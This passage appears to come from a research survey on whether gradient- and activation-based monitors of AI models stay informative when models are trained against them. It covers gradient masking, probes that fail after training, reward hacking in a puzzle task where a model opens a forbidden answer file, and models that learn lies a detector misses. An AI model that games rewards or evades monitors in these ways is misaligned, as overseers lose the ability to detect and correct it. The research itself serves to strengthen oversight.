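A developer who tested the model only with FGSM would think that its robustness had doubled.

More recent work with finer measurements shows the order of events. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches or more often. Combined with the earlier results, this gives the following sequence:

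1. **FGSM works.** The surface around each image is nearly linear early in training. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5 per cent above the loss under FGSM.
2. **The surface bends.** Over 200 to 300 batches, the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's falls from 0.79 to 0.32. Accuracy under PGD has not yet dropped.
3. **Robustness collapses.** This takes about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent.
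4. **The attack stops working.** FGSM images are now so easy that the model is effectively training on unaltered ones. Accuracy on normal images rose from 73 to 80 per cent during the same 100 batches.

After this, the FGSM loss provides no training signal for restoring robustness. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a few batches of PGD training allowed an FGSM-trained model to recover. The model then overfit and recovered several more times.

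The bent surface can leave a model robust to FGSM steps of about the size it trained on but vulnerable to smaller ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed model that had trained on steps of 8/255. It still did well at 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced this behaviour to a new decision boundary between the image and the point where FGSM lands.

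Robustness also collapsed after training against a different one-step attack, which is based on DeepFool and sets its own step size. This time the attack's steps became too short to do harm, and no new boundary appeared. The same kind of training can therefore make a gradient reading fail in more than one way, and a test designed for one failure might miss the other.

### One filter, or the whole network?

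Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with a single layer of four filters (small grids of weights that the network slides across the image). During FGSM training, one filter became an edge detector, which also amplifies random noise. Its weights and its outgoing weights then grew much larger than the rest.

On an unaltered image, the filter's output was mostly negative, so most of the ReLUs after it were off. Adding a little noise switched nearly half of them on. Each ReLU that switches adds a term to the input gradient or removes one, so the gradient at an image was a poor guide to the gradient at nearby points. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about what it had been before the collapse. They couldn't find such a filter in deep networks.

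Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that collapsed networks have a separate, backdoor-like pathway triggered by the FGSM perturbation. One of their models, trained with random-start FGSM, had 77 per cent accuracy under FGSM and zero under PGD. Perturbations for different image classes formed distinct groups in a healthy model but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. Zhao and colleagues infer that the extra pathway dominates the backward pass, while the normal pathway still classifies unaltered images.

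If they are right, a gradient can mostly reflect a part of the network that contributes little to the model's ordinary answers, which would be a serious problem for any monitor that uses gradients to explain an output. But the evidence is mainly a similarity in behaviour, and Pan's results suggest otherwise for deep networks. Pan restored the weight tensors that had changed most during the collapse to their earlier values. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 4 to 13 per cent, compared with about 41 per cent in the healthy model, so the damage seems to be spread across much of the network.

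Pan offers a different account, based on how the loss varies with the weights. Pan kept a running average of recent weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5 per cent but destroyed 69 to 77 per cent of the robustness. The training loss is nearly flat in this direction, so gradient descent hardly corrects drift along it.

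This resembles Keenan and colleagues' argument that backdoors should sit in directions where the loss on trusted data is flat. In both cases, the loss that developers measure barely changes while some other behaviour changes a lot. Pan claims only that the measured loss was nearly flat between the two sets of weights, not that these directions have zero curvature.

Researchers have proposed other causes. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, attribute the collapse to input-gradient entries close to zero, where a tiny change in the weights can flip the sign and so reverse part of the attack. They saw a large jump in the weights in the same epoch as the collapse, and ignoring the smallest 35 per cent of gradient entries prevented the collapse. Their derivation is less convincing than these results, because it relies on an infinite derivative of the sign function that never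 enters the weight updates. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that collapsed models lose almost all the features that help with several classes, but this could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

### Training for gradients that stay useful

Since the gradient fails when the surface bends, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for bending. Their method, GradAlign, adds a multiple of this term to the FGSM training loss:

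Ω = average of (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)))

GradAlign's penalty is zero when the gradients at the image and at its altered copy point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse at any tested value of ε, up to 32/255. Without GradAlign, it collapsed above 6/255, or above 9/255 if each attack started from a random point. In a comparison by Golgooni and colleagues at 8/255, GradAlign reached 47.6 per cent accuracy under PGD attack, close to the 50.0 per cent for PGD training.

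GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times as slow, because minimising a function of the gradient requires a second backward pass through the first. Its penalty puts direct pressure on a gradient statistic, and this makes gradients more informative because a low penalty means that gradients at nearby inputs agree. A penalty on a monitor's score would not necessarily make gradients more informative.

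The reference point for such a penalty may also matter. Pan warns that comparing the model's outputs at the attacked image with those at the attack's random starting point, rather than at the clean image, rewards flattening the direction the attack uses. Pan describes this as a feedback loop that ends in masking. The evidence is mixed, since one run in the paper's appendix that used the random starting point stayed almost as robust as the main method.

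Random starting points help because they also shorten the average perturbation, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed, and a linear approximation works better over a shorter step. Researchers first thought the benefit came from more varied attacks. Cutting the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 without any randomness gave 45.4 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6 per cent for random starts, both in runs stopped early. Teymourian and colleagues still consider variety in step size important, and their method adjusts the steps to the curvature of the loss surface.

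They also developed an early warning, PertAlign, which is the cosine similarity between the input gradients before and after the attack's step. FGSM training computes nearly everything needed for both anyway, so the measure adds almost no cost. For a small step of size α in direction v,

1 − PertAlign ≈ ½α² · |h|²

where h is the part of Hv/|g| at right angles to the gradient g, and H holds the second derivatives with respect to the input. In one run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

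Here the overseer can use gradients to detect masking because the measure compares them at two points. But the measure can miss masking. One of Pan's collapsed models kept a high cosine of 0.85 and high PGD accuracy on the validation images until training ended, yet its accuracy on the test images was below 8 per cent under a standard set of strong attacks. Pan suggests that the model had memorised the validation data, though that would be odd for images held out of training.

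### Gradients that fail by design

In catastrophic overfitting, training produces the masking. Gradients can also fail because of how someone built the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this "obfuscated gradients", a narrower use of the word than in the literature on monitors. They describe three types:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because part of the computation has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Rounding is an example, since its derivative is zero almost everywhere.
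- **Stochastic gradients** come from models that use randomness when they run. One backward pass describes one random draw and may be a poor guide to the average.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as running a network repeatedly on its own output. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that were said to protect a model even against an attacker who knew its weights. None came with a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven appeared robust because they obfuscated gradients, and when attacked in ways that accounted for this, six failed completely and one failed partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the one based on PGD still classified 47 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

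Expert reviewers had accepted these defences, and the designers often did not intend to break the gradients. A monitor could run into the same problems for mundane reasons. A developer might round a fine-tuned model's activations to reduce the compute it needs, or leave on a random component meant only for training. Either change could alter a gradient-based score while the model's answers stayed much the same. Unlike learned masking, these faults are visible in the code, and the developer can often fix them by computing gradients on an unrounded version or averaging over several random draws.

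### When the overseer needs the gradient

Gradient masking protected the defences from attackers who relied on gradients. A gradient-based monitor also relies on gradients, so masking hinders the overseer who uses it to keep the model safe.

The overseer is also less likely than an attacker to notice a misleading gradient. An attacker can run the altered image through the model and see whether it is misclassified. If a useless gradient makes the attack fail, the attacker can try other methods, and only one has to succeed. An overseer who gets a low score from a monitor has no similar test, and can't tell from the score whether the output is harmless or the gradient is misleading.

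Attackers could also get around a masked gradient by using the gradient of another model. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier misclassified 26.6 per cent of images perturbed using its own gradients, and 36.3 per cent of those perturbed using the gradients of a separate, ordinary classifier.

Attacks built on a substitute model work because different image classifiers tend to share the same weaknesses. A monitor can't use a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning in the same way, because the copy lacks any behavior the model learned later.

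Gradient masking depends heavily on the type of training. FGSM training recomputes the gradient at every step and rewards the model when perturbing the input along it does little harm. The closest parallel is a language model whose training uses the monitor's score. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such reward, so catastrophic overfitting is poor evidence that it would suddenly mask a model's gradients. Even FGSM training doesn't always cause sudden masking. On ImageNet with ε of 2/255 or 4/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw gradient alignment decline gradually, with no collapse.

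Other lessons depend less on the setting. Outputs on normal data can even improve while gradients become useless. The change can take fewer than 100 batches, so a developer who checks the monitor only once per epoch would see a sudden break with no warning.

### From input gradients to parameter gradients

All of this evidence of masking concerns input gradients, and it is less clear whether parameter gradients can become masked in the same way. The two kinds of gradient are related. In a fully connected first layer with weights W, let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output Wx, before any ReLU. Then

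parameter gradient = d xᵀ

input gradient = Wᵀd

The input gradient and the parameter gradient both depend on d, which in the earlier model with two weights is the factor (f − 2) · w₂. A slightly altered copy x′ of an image x has gradient d′ at the same place. The cosine similarity between the parameter gradients for x and x′ is cos(d, d′) · cos(x, x′), and the second factor is close to 1 because the images are so similar. If d and d′ had the same direction, the two input gradients would too. So when gradient alignment collapses, d and d′ must point in different directions, and so must the parameter gradients.

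But the change in the parameter gradient may be small. Suppose d = (1, 0.1) and d′ = (1, −0.1), and W multiplies the second direction by 10. The input gradients are then (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, even though d and d′ have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A single oversized filter, like the one in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network, could have this effect. A monitor of parameter gradients might therefore barely register a change that makes FGSM ineffective.

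The nearest equivalent of FGSM training for parameter gradients is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for finding flat regions of the loss. It takes one step of length ρ along the parameter gradient to find nearby weights with a high loss, then updates the model to lower the loss there. As with FGSM, one step may miss the worst case. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) compared the single step with 100 steps in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without SAM, and found that the longer search could raise the loss up to ten times as much. A parameter gradient can therefore be a poor guide to the loss over a finite distance even when no training has targeted it.

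The experiments showed no sign that the single step in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) causes a collapse. SAM improved accuracy on new images, and searching with ten steps instead of one made no clear difference. These results don't rule out gradient masking, since accuracy on unperturbed images also rises in catastrophic overfitting.

There is more direct evidence from language models that penalizing parameter gradients can have unwanted effects. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) asked why sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) helps image models but often makes language models worse. They studied a close relative of SAM that adds the length of the parameter gradient to the training loss. Training can lower this penalty by changing how the model's raw output scores respond to its weights, or by changing the scores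 themselves so that the loss responds less to them. They measured how strongly the penalty would push training toward each kind of change. The two pushes were similar in size for most of training in image models, but in small language models the push to change the scores dominated after the first few steps.

Making the model overconfident is an easy way to change the scores. If the model gives a word probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to that word's logit is p(1 − p), whether or not the word is correct. This is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and only about 0.01 for p = 0.99.

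## What happens to activation monitors when models are trained against them

Most of the evidence on training language models against internal monitors comes from activation probes. This evidence is also relevant to gradient-based monitors, because a layer's parameter gradient depends on its input activations.

If a probe's score falls during training, the model may have stopped behaving badly, or it may still behave badly but with obfuscated representations, meaning activations that no longer trigger the probe. Several groups have produced obfuscation deliberately, but developers need to know how often it happens when they are only trying to improve a model's behaviour. Fel and colleagues measured both the behaviour and the probe's accuracy.

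### Changing the outputs or changing the activations

In their formula for direct pressure, the first term of the gradient makes high-scoring outputs rarer, and the second changes the activations that produce a given output.

For a linear probe, the second term is easy to follow. Suppose that a layer with weights W turns its input x into the activation Wx, and that the probe's score is v · Wx, where v is the direction the probe uses. A training step of size η that lowers the score on x changes W by −ηvxᵀ. The score on any other input x′ then changes by

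−η |v|² (x · x′)

The score therefore falls for every input that resembles x, harmful or not, and nothing in this calculation requires the model's text to change.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) took models that complied with harmful requests and trained them using a probe's score as the loss, plus a penalty for changing their behaviour on ordinary prompts. When the probe was kept fixed, the probe loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores of harmful and harmless answers had fallen together until both were below the probe's threshold. The two groups were still separate, so a new threshold could have told them apart.

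Updating the probe after every training step worked much better. Harmful answers became far less common, and in a separate experiment on honesty under pressure, the model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe. But the models trained against harmfulness rarely refused outright. Some treated a question about bombs as one about cooking, and others produced garbled text. The probe loss penalises signs of harm in the activations but doesn't specify what a good answer would be.

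Developers can remove the second gradient term by using the score only as a reward, computed either on the model in training or on a frozen copy. Every update still changes the trained model's own activations.

### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a behaviour can still be monitored after training depends on how much of the monitor the developer is willing to replace. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels:

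| Level | Monitor used after training | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old probe | Direction, type of probe, layer and model |
| 2 | A new linear probe | Type of probe, layer and model |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe | Layer and model |
| 4 | A new probe at a different layer | Model |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | Nothing |

A monitor that is already running is at level 1. If it fails, a success at level 2 shows that a simple probe can still find the information in the activations. But the developer has to notice the failure and collect labelled examples for the new probe. A success at level 5 gives no evidence about the trained model's activations, because a different model does all the reading.

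Two results appear to disagree because they come from tests at different levels. Libon and colleagues say that their method preserves monitorability, and they are right by the level 2 test. New linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. Libon and colleagues note that this agrees with the earlier findings of *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025). Fel and colleagues repeated the method and found that the old probe failed.

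### Reward hacking and harmful answers

Fel and colleagues first studied reward hacking. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target and told the model not to open a file containing the exact number. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and each update makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Solving a puzzle in fewer tries earned a higher reward, so the model could increase its reward by opening the file.

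Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates. Subtracting an internal score from the reward nearly eliminated this behaviour, and the share of puzzles solved without the file reached 96 to 98 per cent. Because the target was always the lowest number in the range, some of this improvement may come from the model learning to guess it. A penalty along a random direction made no difference, and discarding every attempt that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

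The improvement carried over to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, although none of the models trained with an internal score had trained on chess. They opened the file in at most 0.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent for the original model.

The second experiment used Libon and colleagues' harmfulness setting, with Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed. Fel and colleagues compared the probe loss, which lets gradients pass through the score, with methods that use an internal score only as a reward. This time there was no separate task, so the internal score was the whole reward, but they kept the penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary prompts.

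To test the old probes, the researchers ran stored text through the trained models and used the probes to score the resulting activations. The text came from the original model's attempts for Countdown, and from 1,000 labelled answers in a public dataset for harmfulness. Because the text was the same before and after training, any change in the scores had to come from changes in the activations. The test does not show how well a probe works on text that the trained model writes itself.

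| | Countdown (balanced accuracy) | Harmfulness (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe on the original model | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Old probe, after training through its score | 0.57 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| Old probe, after using a score only as a reward | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| New linear probe, after training through the score | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

The Countdown figures are averages over three runs of 150 updates, while the harmfulness figures come from one run of 50 updates per model.

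Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good and bad cases, depends on the probe's threshold, so it can fall to 0.5 if all the scores shift by the same amount, even though their ranking is unchanged. The Countdown result alone therefore can't rule out a simple shift like the one Libon and colleagues saw with fixed probes. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so its fall in the harmfulness experiment means that the old probe had become much worse at ranking harmful and safe answers, which a new threshold wouldn't fix.

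Fel and colleagues started with a training objective that scored the model's text on a frozen copy, then added the loss of a fixed probe on the trained model's own activations. On Mistral, the old probe's AUROC was 0.82 without this loss and 0.67 with it. On Llama, the figures were 0.84 and 0.74. The rest of the objective was the same, so this is good evidence that the gradient through the probe caused the drop, though again from one run per model.

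Using the score only as a reward is safer for the old probe but still makes it less accurate. On Countdown, its balanced accuracy fell to between 0.87 and 0.90, which raised its average error rate from 2 per cent before training to between 10 and 13 per cent. That is a serious loss for a monitor that has to check millions of outputs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report a less favourable result in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. A reward penalty alone, with no gradient through the probe, was enough to shift the activations that the probe depends on. Dropping the flagged samples from training avoided this shift, but some models still learned to hack in ways that the probe had missed from the start.

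### Where the old probe fails

In the harmfulness experiment, the probe loss acted on layer 19, but old probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. The gradient from the probe passes back through all the earlier layers and changes them. If a developer keeps an unused probe at a nearby layer as a backup, both probes could therefore fail at once.

Developers also can't reliably tell whether a probe still works by checking whether the harmfulness direction has moved. Fel and colleagues estimated this direction as the difference between the average activations of harmful and safe answers. Training through the probe rotated it by up to 62 degrees on Mistral. Training with a reward computed on a frozen copy also rotated it by about 50 degrees, but the old probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. A probe's direction is chosen to separate the two groups, and it can still do that after the difference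 between their averages has rotated, so the developer has to test the probe on labelled examples.

With longer training, the old probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.30 after 400 updates through the probe. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, and nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04. In this setting, level 2 monitoring recovered nearly all the available signal.

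Training through the probe also made the activation vectors longer. To exclude outliers, the training program ignored tokens whose activations were more than twice the original model's median length. Eventually many tokens passed this limit and no longer counted towards the loss. The loss could then be low because activations were too long for the penalty to apply. Longer activations would also lengthen the parameter gradients if the backward signal stayed the same, which could disrupt a monitor that measures gradient size.

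When a frozen copy computes the score, changes in the trained model's activations don't affect it, but the model can still lower the score by writing different text. Judged by behaviour, this approach worked best at first. Among the versions that remained useful on other tasks, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the probe loss. However, these models also refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe prompts that sounded alarming, compared with 2 to 10 per cent.

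Much longer training made the models much less useful. They answered only 40 per cent (Mistral) and 58 per cent (Llama) of the safe prompts, and their answers turned into moralising monologues or repeated refusal phrases. The old probe still worked as a monitor of stored text, with an AUROC of about 0.85.

### Why a blocked concept grows back

Fel and colleagues also studied a small model in which they could calculate exactly how a concept returns after training blocks it. The model has two layers and no nonlinearity. Its input has a core feature c and an unwanted feature u. The first layer turns them into activations with weights W, and the second computes the output with weights w. After the model has learned to use both features, a fixed projection P removes the direction that encodes u:

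output = w · PWx

This corresponds to the limit of a very strong penalty on that direction. Let δ be the output minus the target, and let W_u be the column of W that encodes u. With squared loss and very small steps, gradient descent changes this column at the rate

change in W_u = −(Pw) · average of (δu)

The first factor, Pw, is the part of the second layer's weights that the projection leaves in place, and the model needs it to use the core feature. The second factor measures how much the error depends on u, and it becomes large as soon as the projection stops the model from using u. Neither factor depends on how much of u the model currently encodes in the new direction, so the new encoding starts to grow immediately, even from zero.

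Suppose that the target is c + u, where both features are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. At first the model encodes c along the first of two activation directions and u along the second, with every non-zero weight equal to 1. The projection then removes the second direction:

| | Encoding of u (first, second direction) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the projection | (0, 1) | c + u |
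| Just after it | (0, 1) | c |
| After one step of size 0.1 | (0.1, 1) | c + 0.1u |
| At the end of training | (0.84, 1) | c + u |

The old encoding never changes because no gradient passes through the blocked direction. Training adds a second encoding along the direction that the output layer already uses for c. By the end of training, the output depends on u as much as it did before the intervention, but a probe on the old direction cannot be used to tell how.

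The same effect appears in residual networks, where each layer adds its output to a shared stream of activations. Every layer below the projection then receives a gradient that pushes it to restore the feature. In a small simulated network, a new linear probe could recover u perfectly within 100 steps.

Regrowth happens because using the feature lowers the training loss. If the target did not depend on u, the error after the projection would not depend on u either, and the encoding would not come back. This explanation fits tasks where bad behaviour increases the reward, as opening the file did in Countdown. It is less convincing for the harmfulness experiment, where the reward did not favour harmful answers. The probe loss's direct effect on the activations seems a more likely cause there.

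A short training run can stop before the feature fully returns. If c and u are strongly correlated, the model can recover most of the lost performance by relying more on c, and it shifts back to u only slowly. With a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the best moment leaves reliance on u at 53 per cent of its old level, by which point training has removed 98 per cent of the extra loss caused by the projection. Stopping early has no such benefit when c and u are uncorrelated. Blocking a concept is therefore more promising in a short fine-tune than in long training.

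Recomputing the blocked direction during training can hide the feature from linear probes without removing it. In another simulated network, with nonlinear layers, when the direction was updated rarely, a linear encoding grew back between updates. With frequent updates, linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe could still decode the feature almost perfectly, and the model still used it.

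The network had stored the hidden feature, u, roughly as its product with a core feature, c. If c and u are independently and equally likely to be 1 or −1, the product cu averages zero for either value of u, so a linear probe on the product alone can't find u. A later layer that also has access to c can recover u, but this requires a nonlinear layer above the projection. When Fel and colleagues removed that layer, the model could no longer use the hidden feature.

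They found a similar pattern in DINOv2, an image model that they trained to classify birds while repeatedly erasing linear information about the background from one layer. At that layer, the old and new linear probes had AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. A developer who used only linear probes at the erased layer would have concluded that the background information had gone. (The same paper also penalises gradient attributions, which measure how strongly a model's output depends on a concept.)

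### When a lie detector produces honest models

A monitor can also influence training without adding anything to the loss, by affecting which answers human labellers prefer. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this case in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the information in the prompt. They used about 5 per cent of the data to train a lie detector on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

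They then simulated labellers who like a convincing lie but reject one that the detector flags. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. By the formula they used to turn points into preferences, labellers choose an undetected lie over the truth 73 per cent of the time and a detected lie 12 per cent of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as 5 per cent.)

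If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a model that lies without adapting to the detector earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so lying earns more on average only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. But training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, produced models that lied more than 85 per cent of the time even when the detector caught around 70 per cent of the lies in the dataset. Lying could earn these models more than telling the truth only if they told the kinds of lies that the detector missed.

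Cundy and Gleave identify three conditions that decide between honesty and evasion:

- **The detector's hit rate.** With a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies, the GRPO model lied in 8 per cent of its answers. With one that caught 57 per cent, it lied in 93 per cent. The change between these outcomes was abrupt.
- **How much the model explores.** GRPO rewards the model's own attempts, so it can discover which lies pass. DPO, a method that learns from fixed pairs of answers, kept the lying rate below 25 per cent at realistic hit rates. With a detector that caught 82 per cent of lies, the rate was 15 per cent.
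- **How closely the model must stay to an honest reference.** GRPO includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier, mostly honest version of the model. At a hit rate of about 70 per cent, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers. The penalty mattered much less at a hit rate of about 90 per cent.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a hit rate above 90 per cent, but raising the hit rate also produces more false alarms. Their detector could catch more than 99 per cent of lies only by also flagging over 10 per cent of truthful answers. The required hit rate probably also varies between models. GRPO uses a separate reward model to imitate the labellers, and when Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more precise information about which lies went undetected, training needed a more accurate detector to produce honest models.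 They expect larger models to learn patterns in which lies go undetected from fewer examples, but their tests on models with 1 to 8 billion weights showed no clear trend with size.

Cundy and Gleave computed the reported detector scores by running the trained model's answers through the original model. The trained model's own activations had no effect on those scores, so it must have evaded the detector by changing what it wrote. This was possible because the detector relied partly on wording. The results are therefore not evidence of obfuscated representations.

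Many of the lies that passed the detector still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also produced more false alarms. That is reasonable for a model that lies in 93 per cent of its answers. The DPO model was truthful 85 per cent of the time but also had raised scores, so a lower threshold would mostly have flagged honest answers.

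## What happens when a gradient statistic becomes a training target

The most direct test of the title question would be to train a language model against a gradient-based monitor's score and then run the monitor again on labelled examples. The closest experiments each do part of this. Some add a gradient to the training loss, one uses a gradient-based monitor to choose training data, and others penalise large gradients for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

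As with activation probes, a lower gradient statistic after training against it doesn't necessarily mean the model behaves better. Checking this requires a measure of behaviour that doesn't use the gradient, such as accuracy on test cases where the bad habit gives the wrong answer.

### How a gradient enters a loss

If the loss includes a gradient, training has to differentiate that gradient, which involves the Hessian H. For example, if the loss includes half the squared length of the parameter gradient g, the derivative of that term is Hg. A program can compute Hg without constructing H. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes the standard method, which treats the forward and backward passes as a single network of twice the depth and runs an ordinary backward pass through it.

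A cheaper method computes the gradient twice, once at the current weights w and once after a small step along the gradient:

Hg ≈ [g(w + εg) − g(w)] / ε

In the two-weight model at (1, 1), the exact product is (−1, −1). The formula gives (−0.97, −0.97) with ε = 0.01 and (−0.71, −0.71) with ε = 0.1. A training step subtracts this product, which raises both weights. In this example, the step both shortens the gradient and brings the output closer to the target.

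*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much computation a penalty on the gradient's length adds by counting matrix multiplications. An ordinary training step takes about 3L multiplications for a network with L layers. The penalty raises this to about 6L with the two-gradient method and 9L with double backpropagation, which also needs more memory. In the paper's tests on residual networks, the two-gradient method was more than twice as fast as double backpropagation. The saving varies by network. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports savings of about 10 per cent on small digit classifiers and 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 networks.

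Penalising the gradient's length adds little to training time when developers train language models by reinforcement learning, because generating the answers takes most of the time. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became only about 1 per cent longer.

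### Measuring reliance on a concept

A model can represent a concept without using it. For example, a program that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender but not use it to score the application. Fel and colleagues wanted to train models not to rely on a chosen concept, so they needed a measure of reliance that they could add to the loss.

They split the model at one layer. The layers up to that point, the encoder, turn the input into activations z. The remaining layers, the readout, turn z into a number s(z), such as the score for one class. If v is a direction of length one that encodes the concept, two of their measures are

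Gradient = ∇s(z) · v

Gradient × Input = (∇s(z) · v) × (z · v)

Gradient measures how quickly the output would change if the activations contained more of the concept. Gradient × Input multiplies this by the amount they already contain. The penalty is the mean square of either measure. Both measures use the gradient with respect to activations, rather than parameters or inputs. A backward pass computes this gradient on the way to the other two.

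Training can lower these measures in several ways. Suppose that a bird classifier has two activations, z₁ and z₂. At first z₁ encodes the bird, c, and z₂ encodes the background, u, so v is the direction of z₂:

| | Activations | Readout | Output | Gradient | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (c, u) | z₁ + 2z₂ | c + 2u | 2 | 2u |
| Readout ignores the background | (c, u) | z₁ | c | 0 | 0 |
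| Encoder erases the background | (c, 0) | z₁ + 2z₂ | c | 2 | 0 |
| Encoder moves the background | (c + 2u, 0) | z₁ | c + 2u | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the output no longer depends on the background. The last row shows obfuscation, because both measures have fallen to zero even though the output depends on the background exactly as it did at the start.

Using the gradient of the training loss instead of the output adds another problem. By the chain rule, the loss gradient contains the model's error as a factor, so it is zero whenever the model fits its training examples exactly. Fel and colleagues point out that this holds even for a model that relies only on the unwanted concept.

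### Birds and backgrounds

Their main test of these penalties again used the image model DINOv2. They trained it to tell landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 images in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so it could predict the labels equally well from the bird or the background. They then tested it on 256 birds, each placed on both backgrounds, and reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

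Worst-group accuracy was 51.6 per cent with ordinary training and between 93 and 97.7 per cent with the penalties at the last layer. The test includes birds on the wrong background, which a model relying on the background would misclassify, so the improvement is strong evidence that the model's behaviour changed.

The penalty needs a direction for the background. To find it, the researchers showed the model 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, and subtracted the average activations for land from those for water. When they kept this direction fixed throughout training, the readout stopped responding to the background along it, but the encoder began to encode the background along a different direction, as in their two-layer model.

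Recomputing the direction during training largely solved the problem. With an update every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85 to about 95 per cent after the first update and stayed there. With an update every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background fell sharply at each update and then grew back.

Fel and colleagues could track this regrowth because they recomputed the background direction at every step for measurement. Gradient × Input along the current direction showed reliance on the background that the penalty missed because it still used the old direction. A gradient-based monitor with a stored direction could miss reliance in the same way, even if it computes a fresh gradient for every input. To update the direction, the developer needs labelled pairs of examples and has to know which concept to look for.

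The result also depends on how the developer finds the direction. In tests with a frozen encoder, worst-group accuracy was about 90 per cent using the difference between averages and about 80 per cent using the direction of a probe trained to detect the background. Training a probe tends to select directions with little unrelated variation, because they make the background easier to detect, but the readout may rely on the background along other directions.

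Reliance can also be spread over several directions. In another experiment, a classifier was trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In its training data, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, a visible tube that treats the condition. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3 per cent after ordinary training and 56.0 per cent after training on balanced data. The researchers used a language model to pick out features that looked like shortcuts, then penalised reliance on them. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, and in several cases matched or exceeded the result for balanced data. The test had only 25 patients per group, so each patient changed a group's accuracy by four points.

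In a further check, Fel and colleagues covered parts of photographs of chain saws. They had trained one readout to depend on the wood and another on the saw. Covering the wood lowered the first readout's class score by about 75 per cent, while covering the saw barely changed it. These changes in score are better evidence of reliance than a low attribution score, because they don't depend on the measure used in training.

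### Ignoring the background or erasing it

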